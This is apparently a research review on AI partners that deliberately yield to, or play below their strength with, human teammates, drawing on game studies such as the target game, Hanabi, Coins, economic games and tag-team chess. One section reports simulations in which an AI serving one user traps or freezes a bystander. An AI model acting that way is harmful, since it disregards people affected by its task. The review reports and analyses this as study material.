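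To prepare the training examples, a language model estimates how likely each piece of existing code was, given what came before. The method keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The combined probability is about 0.85 for the first three pieces and about 0.25 for all four. The assistant learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

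Eighteen people tried both this assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions. The new assistant was trained with a looser threshold of about 6%, and fourteen people preferred it. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the ordinary one's 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary assistant, and deleted less of what they had accepted. The study doesn't show that people solved more problems with the new one, although a simulated programmer did in separate tests.

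Like the Bottom-Feeder agent, this assistant leaves the more important choices to the human, but its own work is necessary because someone has to write the predictable code.

People's preference for an assistant doesn't prove that the assistant gives them more control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants and found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Ellis and colleagues have stronger evidence than ratings alone, because people in their study also kept more of the code they accepted.

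### When helping one person hurts another

Each team in Gao and colleagues' trial had only one human. If a team had two, a monster left to one of them would be unavailable to the other.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated small rooms with a user, a bystander and an AI that helped only the user. Compared with an AI that acted at random, one that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of the rooms, depending on what the AI could do. For an AI that guessed the user's goal, the range was 49% to 96%.

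The AI could do this without aiming to harm the bystander. In one room, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back and ended up standing on the goal. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them wouldn't help the user. The 96% figure comes from tests in which the AI could also freeze the bystander for three steps. An AI that guessed the user's goal often froze the bystander when they moved near the user.

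Yang and colleagues then trained an AI to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 rooms where the AI that served only the user had made the bystander worse off. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these rooms and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a more general way to combine the interests of several people. The method accounts for the goals each person might have, without inferring their actual ones, and draws on social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision.

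## When does yielding look like incompetence?

When an AI passes up a valuable target, the human can't tell from the move alone whether the AI is leaving room for its partner or playing badly. In their first experiment, Mayer and colleagues asked players how much they agreed with eight statements about each agent, including "The bot was competent". The answers suggest how players interpreted such moves.

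With 15 targets, players rated the Bottom-Feeder less competent than every other agent, even the Ignorant agent, which took targets the players were chasing. Mayer and colleagues report no such low rating with 5 targets, although the Bottom-Feeder followed the same rule.

Players with 15 targets also thought the Bottom-Feeder's playing style was unlike their own. They said the same of the Ignorant agent, which is surprising because it goes after valuable targets, as people tend to. Players may have been judging whether an agent kept out of their way as well as which targets it chose.

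Players' answers to "I understood the bot's intentions" didn't differ between agents, so the Bottom-Feeder apparently didn't confuse people more than the other agents. But people can feel that they understand an agent and still be wrong. One player liked the Bottom-Feeder because it seemed to be "holding down an area of the platform", but the Bottom-Feeder has no such rule, and the description fits the Divide agent better.

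Even with 15 targets, the Bottom-Feeder was more popular than the Ignorant agent. In Mayer and colleagues' regression, the weight of the competence ratings was −0.17 with 5 targets and +0.07 with 15. The Bayes factors were 1.4 and 1.5, too close to 1 to show whether competence affected people's choices.

The regression also tests only whether competence matters once the other seven answers are known. If a player enjoys the game less because the agent seems to be wasting its time, the regression may attribute the player's choice to fun, the strongest predictor with 15 targets, even though apparent incompetence reduced the fun. The Bottom-Feeder could have lost support this way.

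### Mistakes that people notice in Hanabi

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for which kinds of moves make people dislike an AI partner. They used Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards. Two players build five piles, one for each colour, by adding cards in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use up a hint to tell the partner which of the partner's cards have a particular colour or number. Each correctly placed card earns a point, up to 25, and the game ends after three wrong placements.

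Siu and colleagues analysed data from 241 people, who each played four games with one AI partner and four with another. The eight partners ranged from a program that made random legal moves to several that had learned through trial and error. Participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score. They rated each partner on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities, and the researchers combined six of these answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

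The score correlated only weakly with these ratings, at 0.35. Without the random program, the correlation was 0.20, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The two programs that scored best with unfamiliar AI partners also received low ratings from people.

Siu and colleagues also examined dominated moves, which give a worse result than some other move whatever the other players do. Suppose the red pile has reached 2, and the AI knows from earlier hints that it is holding a red 3. If it throws the card away instead of playing it, the team gives up a point for nothing. The human knows this because they can see the card and remember the hints.

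People tended to give lower ratings to programs that discarded playable cards more often in games with other programs. Excluding the random program, Siu and colleagues estimate that the teamwork rating drops by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale, for each additional 1% of turns on which a program discards a playable card.

But this estimate of 9 points per percentage point goes well beyond the data. The other seven programs made the mistake on at most 0.5% of turns, so the estimated drop over the range people experienced is about 4.5 points. The random program made it on 4.1% of turns, so its rating would have to be 37 points below that of a program that never made the mistake, which is impossible on a 35-point scale. When Siu and colleagues included the random program, the estimate fell to 2.5 points.

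The programs also differed in many other ways. Two received similar ratings even though one discarded playable cards several times as often as the other. The data therefore support a link between these mistakes and low ratings but can't show how much harm a single mistake does.

More direct evidence comes from a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", which people could click during the game. Siu and colleagues deliberately gave no examples of questionable moves. In 13% of the clicks that followed a discard, the AI had enough information to tell that the card it threw away was playable. In 43% of the clicks that followed a play, it had enough information to tell that the card wouldn't fit. Both mistakes were rare in games between programs, so people seem to notice them.

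Most clicks followed other moves, though. Some of these may have been poor in ways the study didn't count. Others may have been sensible moves whose purpose the human missed, so an AI can seem to make obvious mistakes even when it makes none.

### When a low-value target is a mistake

An AI that chooses the worst target on purpose can still add to the team score, since catching a target worth 3 adds 3 points. The catch is a mistake only if the AI could have added more by doing something else. The Hanabi results don't necessarily count against this choice, because they involve throwing away a playable card, which gives up a point.

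Suppose three targets are worth 10, 7 and 3, and each partner has time for one catch. The human is chasing the 10 and can't reach the other two. The table shows the team score for each choice the AI could make.

| The AI takes | If the human would catch the 10 | If the human would miss the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The 7 | 17 | 7 |
| The 3 | 13 | 3 |

Taking the 3 instead of the 10 gains 3 points if the human catches the 10 and loses 7 if not, so neither move dominates the other. But taking the 3 is 4 points worse than taking the 7 whether or not the human catches the 10, so it is a dominated move as long as the 7 is free, meaning that the human won't get it.

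If the 7 weren't there, taking the 3 would be a reasonable way to help a reliable partner. The Bottom-Feeder would take the 3 either way, because its rule ignores whether a better target is free. A better target is more often free when there are 15 targets on screen than when there are 5, so the rule should produce more clear mistakes with 15.

This would explain why players thought poorly of the Bottom-Feeder's competence when targets were plentiful, and it fits the Hanabi results. People can accept a partner that takes the less valuable option, but they object when it passes up points that nobody else will get. Neither study tested this explanation directly. A future study could count the valuable targets that left the circle uncaught when the Bottom-Feeder could have caught them, and check whether players who saw more of these rated it lower.

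Waste is also easier to spot in the target game, where the colouring shows each target's value, than in Hanabi, where players have to remember the hints and know which cards the piles need. But Hanabi players take turns and can study every move, while players in the target game are busy with their own targets.

Some people see an AI's moves as wasted even when it is meant to help directly. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), participants solved puzzles with an AI that could step in and make moves. They generally found it competent, but eight doubted its usefulness, and some of them called its moves random or pointless. One participant said it mostly repeated moves they had already made, so to them it added nothing, much like an agent that catches a target worth zero.

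### Kindness and ability

Psychologists have found that people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can achieve what they want). In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied 501 participants across three experiments to see how these judgements affect people's choice of AI partners.

The participants played Coins, a game in which two players collect coins in a small room. Each player has a colour, and every coin matches one of the two. In the original version, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour. A considerate player therefore leaves the other's coins alone, and gives up points by doing so because each player has a separate score, whereas partners in the target game share one total.

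McKee and colleagues trained one type of agent on only its own reward and another on both players' rewards. They also made a clumsy version of each by overriding half of its moves. People thought that the agents trained on both players' rewards were warmer than those trained only on their own, and that the clumsy versions were less competent than the others.

In the first two experiments, people compared agents after playing with them. Each step up in an agent's warmth rating more than doubled the odds that they would prefer it, while each step up in competence reduced those odds by about a fifth. In the third experiment, after one round with an agent, people chose whether to play the next with it or alone. This was a more demanding test than asking for an opinion, because they could earn more money in the next round. Warmth again doubled the odds of choosing the agent, but competence made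 no clear difference.

People preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the capable one, but this doesn't mean that they want incompetent partners. A selfish agent that plays well can take more of the human's coins. That can't fully explain the preference, because competence still counted against an agent after McKee and colleagues accounted for people's scores. They leave the cause open. When partners share a score, the human also benefits from the AI's skill, so people have less reason to hold that skill against it.

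Players didn't always appreciate the considerate agents' restraint. One described an agent as "almost too cautious", and another thought one was "too nice". A third said an agent "wasn't very smart" but also complained about its erratic movements, so this player may have been reacting to the clumsiness the researchers had added rather than to the agent's restraint.

Restraint is also unusually easy to recognise in Coins, because the colour of a coin shows whose it is. In the target game, a target worth 10 doesn't belong to anyone until a player clicks on it. When the Omit agent gives up a target that the human has just clicked on, the human can see why. The Bottom-Feeder also passes up valuable targets that the human hasn't clicked on, and the reason isn't shown on the screen.

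Competence may matter more when the partners depend on each other. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play Hanabi with another person, a program based on human strategies, and a program that had learned by playing with the first one. On a scale from 1 to 6 for cooperativity, the students rated the person 4.1, the first program 3.7 and the second 2.4. They learned which partners were human only after playing, but before giving these ratings.

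Across these games and a fact-checking task with four chatbots, ratings of cooperativity had an average correlation of 0.74 with competence and 0.57 with warmth. Attig and colleagues had expected a closer link with competence, and the difference is partly due to the cooperativity questionnaire, which asks about a partner's capabilities as well as its behavior.

The two studies also measured different things, since people can think a partner cooperates well without wanting to play with it again. Still, the results are compatible. In Coins, a capable partner can use its skill against you, so its intentions matter a lot. In Hanabi, your partner wants the same result you do but can ruin it through incompetence. The target game is closer to Hanabi in this respect, although the human can keep scoring after the AI makes a poor choice.

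### Would an explanation help?

In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that observers first took for a mistake and later saw as the turning point of the game. Siu and colleagues use this example, known as Move 37, to warn that a good long-term move can look like a dominated one. This matters more in a team, because a teammate confused by such a move may stop trusting the program, while an opponent's confusion does it no harm.

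Siu and colleagues suggest either training the AI to avoid such moves or telling the human about them, and the reasons for them, in advance. Training the AI to avoid them would defeat the point of yielding deliberately, so explaining them in advance is more relevant here. The researchers didn't test either approach.

Designers can also try to make an AI's moves easier to interpret. Some of the best-rated partners in the Hanabi study were trained with a method that discourages private conventions. One of them acted only on information from the game itself, without reading hidden meanings into its partner's moves. This may have made its play easier to follow, but these programs also played well, so the ratings don't show which quality people liked.

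Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) tested readable behaviour more directly in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*. They first showed 300 people a few moves by players on a grid and asked which of two goals each player was heading for. When the AI controlling the players wasn't designed to make their goals clear, people were right 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

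Yu and colleagues then gave the AI a bonus during training for moves that would help people guess its goal. They calculated the bonus using a model of how an observer updates their beliefs after each move. People guessed the AI's goal considerably better when they watched the resulting AI.

An AI can make its goal easier to read without taking a longer route. Suppose there are two goals to the AI's right, one near the top of the grid and the other near the bottom. Moving up first strongly suggests to an observer that the AI is heading for the top goal, while moving right first would fit either goal. The route to the top goal is no longer when the AI moves up first.

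In the main experiment, 400 people each played 30 rounds with one of five AI partners. Each pair earned points only if both players reached goals of the same shape, and they couldn't talk to each other. The AI that accounted for people's beliefs about its intentions did better than the other four, including one trained with a model of people who ignore their partner's moves.

In one layout, this AI moved up to signal that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people went for the star too. With an AI trained through self-play, which moved down without making its goal clear, 5 of 13 people reached a matching goal. Yu and colleagues chose this layout to illustrate a large difference. In another layout, the two AIs did about equally well.

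Signals help only if the human attends to them. With simulated partners that tried to infer the AI's goal, the AI that accounted for its partner's beliefs scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the one that expected to be ignored. When the simulated partners did ignore the AI, the first scored 0.58 and the second 0.63.

Readable movement probably wouldn't help the Bottom-Feeder much, because the human can already see from the cross-hairs which target it is chasing, but doesn't know why. Yu and colleagues also measured how well the pairs performed, not how competent people thought the AI was, and their AI never explained itself in words.

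Mayer and colleagues' agents didn't explain their strategies either, and there appears to be no published test of a Bottom-Feeder that does.

This test would be simple to run. Before the game, the agent could tell half of the players, "I'll take the low-value targets so you can have the best ones", and give the other half only the usual greeting. The Omit agent should also explain its strategy to half of its players, in case people just like an agent that talks to them.

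If players rate the Bottom-Feeder poorly because they don't realise it is yielding, the explanation should make the agent seem more competent. If they object to the waste, the explanation should help much less with 15 targets, because they will still see a target worth 7 leave the circle while the agent chases one worth 1. They might then decide that the agent means well but has a bad plan.

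## Do people slacken or take advantage when an AI gives way?

An AI that leaves the 10-point target to its human partner relies on that person to pursue it. The person might take advantage of the AI's restraint for private gain, or might try less hard. Economists have studied exploitation mostly in games where each player has a separate payoff. The evidence on effort comes from studies of AI advisers and team games.

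### Exploiting a cooperative machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments in which people played short games for money with either an anonymous person or an AI. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, giving each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

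When the first player had trusted them, 75% of second players chose the even split if that player was human, but only 34% did if it was an AI. They hadn't expected the AI to be more selfish, since 83% had predicted it would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human.

The table shows how often people cooperated in five of the games.

| | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
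| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity (last move) | 43% | 22% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

In the first four games, a player who expects the other to cooperate can earn more by being selfish. The Reciprocity game is the most direct test of how people treat a kind partner, because the AI had taken a risk to benefit the human and had nothing extra to gain. Most people kept everything, and they felt less guilty than people who had done the same to a human.

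Stag Hunt is different because defecting against a cooperative partner lowers a player's own score from 100 points to 50, though it leaves the partner with nothing. People cooperated with the AI about as often as with a human, and the small gap could be due to chance. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people exploit machines mainly for what they gain, not to beat them.

People may not treat AI this way everywhere. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). In the Trust game, 56% of second players shared with an AI and 66% with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated with AIs and humans at almost the same rate. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans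 rated theirs at 0.7. The American figures came from the earlier experiments, which recruited people through a different website, so nationality may not explain the whole difference.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found no difference in how much people cooperated with human and artificial partners when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma once. In repeated games, people cooperated less with the artificial partner, even though it was acting on behalf of a human.

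*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 146 studies that compared artificial partners with equally capable human ones. People were considerably less generous and considerate towards the artificial partners. But their strategic choices in economic games, their performance and their engagement with the task didn't differ significantly.

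People seem to cooperate more with an AI when they can talk with it. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Zhen Wang and colleagues (2024) found that agents based on language models can overcome people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games with GPT-5.2. How much people cooperated with the AI depended mainly on whether the two could chat, and a single exchange was enough to make a difference. An AI that explains why it is giving way might therefore get a better response than a silent one.

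### What is left to exploit when partners share a score

A second player in the Trust game gains 30 points by leaving the AI with nothing. Partners who share a score can't gain at each other's expense, because every point goes into the same total. A person who takes the 10 that the AI left is doing what the AI's designers wanted.

The 2025 study by Karpus and colleagues covers machines that work for somebody else, such as another person's self-driving car, and explicitly excludes AI tools that serve their user's own goals. Stag Hunt is closer to a team with one score, because a selfish choice loses the person points. In that game, people treated the AI much as they treated a human.

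A person who cares about their own score can still take advantage. Mayer and colleagues' Omit agent avoids whatever target the human has clicked. Suppose there are two targets worth 9, one near each partner. A player could click the one near the AI first, hoping to come back for the other. This might raise the player's score, but if the second target leaves the circle in the meantime, the team loses 9 points.

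The person can also save effort by letting the AI do the work. Pay in Mayer and colleagues' first experiment didn't depend on the score, so a player could have done this without earning less. So when a team has one score, exploiting an AI would mostly mean slackening.

Public-goods games offer a partial test, because players pay into a common fund but keep whatever they don't contribute. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds. Each player received 100 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.5 and divided the result equally among the four players, so each token contributed returned only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it.

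One type of bot always contributed all 100 tokens, which gave every other player 37.5 tokens even if they contributed nothing. Another matched the group's average from the previous round, and a third never contributed. Mutzner and colleagues told some groups that the bot was an AI and others that it was a person.

People's contributions depended mainly on what they and their group had contributed in the round before. Calling the bot an AI changed contributions by less than 5 tokens, if at all. The bot's strategy also made little difference, so people didn't noticeably slacken when the bot always gave everything. But only about 27 groups played with each type of bot, and members of the same group influence one another, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

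Players also saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had been generous, but a player in the target game can watch the AI pass up a valuable target. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label might matter more if people could see what the AI did.

*The art of compensation* describes a less reassuring experiment. It used a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must pay enough into a common fund or its members risk losing what they kept. Three of the six members in each mixed group were AI agents that had avoided the loss in earlier tests. The mixed groups avoided it no more often than groups of people did, but the people in them earned more on average. They probably paid in less and left more of the cost to the agents. Of the experiments with a common goal, this one looks most like slackening, although people were holding back money rather than effort.

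### Can a partner be too generous?

A group can become annoyed with a generous member even when no one exploits that member. Parks and Stone (2010), in *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members from the Group*, found that people wanted to remove members who gave a lot to a shared resource and used little of it. Some felt such a member set an unwelcome standard for everyone else, and others felt the member was breaking the rules.

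The Bottom-Feeder agent roughly fits this description, since it works constantly and leaves the best targets to its partner. Its low popularity when there were 15 targets could partly reflect the same dislike, though its visible waste is a simpler explanation. People may also feel less obliged to match an AI's generosity than a person's.

No published study appears to have tested whether people want to expel an AI for being too generous. Mutzner and colleagues came closest with a bot that always contributed everything, but its partners couldn't identify it as the generous one. A direct test would show each member's contributions and let the group vote on whom to remove, with half of the groups believing that the generous member is an AI.

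### Does a weaker AI keep people working?

A change in the human's effort can decide whether yielding helps the team. If the human can't switch to another target, an AI that leaves them a 10 and takes a 3 raises the team's average score only when the human catches the 10 more than 70% of the time. If the human relaxes and their catch rate drops from 90% to 60%, an average gain of 2 points becomes a loss of 1.

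An AI that does less might also make people try harder. Athey, Bryan and Gans argued in 2020 that people may put in less effort when the AI they use is better. Dell'Acqua modeled this idea and tested it with professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

In the model, a person can either follow the AI's advice or check it. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, and checking always gives the right answer but reduces the payoff by 0.2, so checking is worth 0.8. If the AI's advice has a 75% chance of being right, the person does better to check, and the decision is always correct. If the advice has an 85% chance of being right, the person does better to follow it, and 15% of the decisions are wrong. The more accurate AI therefore leads to worse decisions, although the person is better off.

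Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters, who each judged from short profiles whether 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The profiles described real people who had taken an international maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, while others received advice from an AI and knew whether it was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the main analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

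| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

These estimates adjust for differences between recruiters. The paper's main claim is that people did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference is clearer on the scale that also counts recruiters' confidence, where p is 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the analysis.

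The difference in time is much larger. Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. But those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the better AI doesn't seem to have made recruiters slacken. The weaker AI made people take longer, perhaps because they had to weigh advice they didn't trust. Recruiters with the weaker AI didn't clearly open more sections of the applications, which was Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort.

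The extra time also achieved little. Jason Collins (2024), in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, notes that the 85%-accurate AI would have made more correct decisions without the recruiters. They overruled it often enough to bring the result down to 74%. In the model, a person who checks is always right, but recruiters working alone were wrong over a quarter of the time. For this task, they should have followed the better AI more often.

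Dell'Acqua also estimates that recruiters followed the 75% AI on only 53% of applications. To get 75.4% of decisions right while following it so rarely, they would have had to overrule about 95% of its mistakes, which is hard to believe when recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would hold up in a new experiment, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. The instructions gave a higher percentage for the better AI and also described it in warmer terms, so recruiters may have reacted to the wording. The paper was still unpublished in December 2024. A replication could describe the same AI in different ways, which would show whether designers can keep people alert without making the AI worse.

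Even a successful replication would be weak evidence about yielding. A recruiter who stops paying attention still has a recommendation to follow, but if a player in the target game does so, nobody catches the 10 that the AI left. The partner's motive also differs, since the Bottom-Feeder gives its partner a visible reason to keep working, whereas the weaker adviser gives its partner a reason to doubt the advice.

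### When an AI replaces a human teammate

People may also slacken when an AI teammate dominates the game. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) tested what happens when an automated player joins a team in a Nintendo game. Teams had one minute to collect the ingredients for a recipe, and the automated player was better than the vast majority of people. According to Roberto (2024), in *What Happens When Your Team Adds an AI Teammate?*, over 100 teams of two played six all-human rounds, then six with an AI in place of one player.

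In a study published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in July 2025, teams scored less after an AI joined, even though it was usually the better player. The scores of highly skilled teams did not fall. According to an account by Columbia Business School, people also collected less themselves and bumped into their teammates more. An earlier summary of the paper reports that they put in less effort and trusted their team less.

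Effort is hard to separate from coordination here. A person whose fast partner grabs the nearest ingredients will collect less even when trying just as hard. That alone wouldn't lower the team's total, but the collisions might. Roberto also reports that performance recovered after several rounds, which suggests people were learning to play with the AI and hadn't given up.

By contrast, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) found that the problem lasted in a virtual-reality experiment. Teams with an AI member did worse than all-human teams, especially when the task was hard. Their human members were less engaged and communicated less, and this continued even as their opinion of the AI improved.

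Both experiments compared an AI with a human teammate. Testing whether a less dominant AI keeps people working would require comparing a strong AI with the same AI holding back. The results also conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that people are about as engaged with artificial partners as with human ones. Their human and artificial partners were equally good, though, so engagement may suffer mainly when the AI is much better than the person. That is also when designers are most likely to consider having the AI yield.

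### Effort over weeks

Mayer and colleagues compared agents that hold back with one that mostly doesn't, but each person played for only twelve minutes, and their partner seemed to change every round. People might start to take their time once they discover that the AI always leaves them the best targets, but that would probably take longer than three minutes with the same partner.

The *Honor of Kings* trial was longer, with 20 matches per person. Players took part in more of their team's fights when they played with the helpful agent, which doesn't look like slackening. But Gao and colleagues had trained the agent to increase their participation in fights, so the players' better results could come from their own effort, the agent's help or both. The players were also experienced and may have had stronger habits than someone new to the game.

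Neither study can show what happens once the novelty wears off. People might come to rely on the help and lose some of their skill, or they might get more practice at the valuable targets and improve. To find out, researchers could have people play the target game several times a week for a month, always with the same agent. A simple measure of effort would be the time a player takes to choose each new target, which the Delay agent already relies on. Occasional rounds without the AI would show whether the player was getting better or worse.

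## What other kinds of deliberately weaker play help a human partner?

Besides leaving its partner the best targets or pausing between moves like the Delay agent, an AI can hold back by sometimes choosing at random, making chess moves that a stronger engine would reject, or giving advice that is less accurate overall. Teams have done better with each of these kinds of weaker play, which solve different problems. Researchers have tested the random choices and one version of the chess moves with people, but the results on advice below come from simulations.

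### Random choices that break a deadlock

Partners can get stuck even when each chooses sensibly. For example, an AI might head for a target worth 10 when that is the only one its human partner can reach. If the AI mistakenly went for a target worth 9 instead, the human could take the 10 and the pair would get 19.

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether such mistakes could help larger groups. They recruited 4,000 people online and placed them in networks of 20 players, each linked to a few neighbours. Players chose one of three colours, could change it at any time, and saw only their neighbours' colours. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour, and players earned up to $3 extra for a quick solution within five minutes.

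In most groups, bots replaced three of the people without the other players knowing. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time.

*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) uses a smaller network with two colours to show how a group gets stuck. Suppose Ann and Bob are neighbours and both are red. Each has two other neighbours, all blue. Ann clashes only with Bob, but if she turned blue she would clash with two people. Bob is in the same position, so neither changes colour. The blue players have no clashes, so they don't change either.

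Now suppose Ann turns blue by mistake. This creates two clashes instead of one, but her two blue neighbours can fix them by turning red. If they both do this before Ann changes back, no clashes remain. When all six players in this network start with random colours and always try to minimise their own clashes, they get stuck 24% of the time. Jones and colleagues show that one player who sometimes chooses at random is enough to eventually free the group.

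The table shows how many groups found a solution and the median time, with failures counted as 300 seconds. The figures come from the supplement to Shirado and Christakis's paper. Groups without bots solved 20 of 30 games, with a median of 232 seconds.

| How often the bots chose at random | Bots with the most neighbours | Bots with the fewest neighbours | Bots in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
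| Never | 12 of 20 (171 s) | 10 of 20 (267 s) | 9 of 20 (300 s) |
| 10% | 17 of 20 (103 s) | 13 of 20 (159 s) | 11 of 20 (269 s) |
| 30% | 10 of 20 (298 s) | 14 of 20 (71 s) | 10 of 20 (297 s) |

Only the groups whose bots chose at random 10% of the time and had the most neighbours clearly beat the all-human groups (p = 0.015). Shirado and Christakis made nine such comparisons, so even if the bots had no effect, at least one comparison would look this good about an eighth of the time. The evidence is stronger when the analysis allows for the difficulty of each network (p = 0.005), but the experiment had only 20 groups of each kind and needs repeating.

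A bot has to make some mistakes to end a deadlock, but too many keep creating new clashes. If three bots each choose at random 30% of the time, at least one does so in 66% of rounds. At 10%, the figure is 27%, which leaves the group more time to settle. A bot's position also matters, because one with many neighbours gives more people a reason to change colour.

The bots also affected how people played with each other. When the central bots never tried an apparently bad colour, people became less willing to try one and stayed stuck for longer. With 10% noise, people near the centre experimented more and those at the edge experimented less. Deadlocks became shorter, even between people with no bot neighbours.

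The benefit shrank when a network had many possible solutions, because groups could find one without help. In simulations by Jones and colleagues, random choices hindered the group when each player had many neighbours.

People were less satisfied with noisier bots as neighbours, even though a little noise gave the best results. In a further experiment, Shirado and Christakis told 340 people which of their neighbours were bots. These groups took about 153 seconds, compared with 103 for groups that weren't told, a difference that could be due to chance. One player started changing colour deliberately to give the bots more room.

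Bots that imitate people may be less useful to a human partner. The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes a group-formation game in which bots trained on human behaviour adapted slowly. Groups that mixed people and bots did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

### Chess moves that a weaker partner can follow

A chess engine usually chooses a move as if it will also make its side's next one. If a weaker partner might have to take over, a safer move can be better.

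Suppose a brilliant move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the next player finds the one good follow-up, and 30% otherwise. A plain move gives a 65% chance whoever plays next. The engine always finds the follow-up, but its partner finds it only 20% of the time. If a coin toss decides who moves next, the brilliant move gives an 80% chance when the engine moves and 40% when the partner does, or 60% on average, so the plain move is better. The brilliant move would be better if the partner found the follow-up more than 40% of the time.

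Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built chess engines for two games that pair a strong player with a weak one. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it, and they can't consult each other. In Hand and Brain, the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that in Hand and Brain he often names the piece for a second-best move because that move suits a weaker partner.

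The weak partner was a version of Maia that imitates players in roughly the bottom fifth of an online chess site. Hamade and colleagues compared three new engines with Leela, which plays far better than any human:

- Tree looks ahead as if everyone played like Maia.
- Expector uses models of the other players to work out what each of its moves is likely to lead to, then picks the one with the best average result.
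- Attuned is a version of Leela with extra training on 10,000 games played by teams of Leela and Maia.

Each new engine teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and another copy of Maia. The table shows the new engine's share of the points, with a draw counted as half a win. The last column shows how it did against Leela in ordinary chess, without partners.

| Engine | Tag team | Hand and Brain | Alone against Leela |
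|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (Hand and Brain version) |
| Maia in the strong partner's role | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines were much weaker than Leela but were better partners. Being weaker isn't enough, though, because Maia was also weaker and did badly in the same role.

In the tag-team game, the Expector's average move lowered its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Each had the same program as its partner, but that program lost only 3.37 points per move when paired with the Expector, compared with 4.21 when paired with Leela. The Expector's own moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than Leela's on average, but its partner's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's partner.

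Some of that difference came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. When Hamade and colleagues changed the Expector so that it only set traps, it scored 62.5%, compared with 57% when it only helped its own partner. In Hand and Brain, Tree's partner played slightly worse moves than it would have chosen without Tree, but Tree won because its opponents made bigger mistakes. A team without opponents, like the one in the target game, can't benefit from traps, so the 57% score is the best guide to what helping alone can do.

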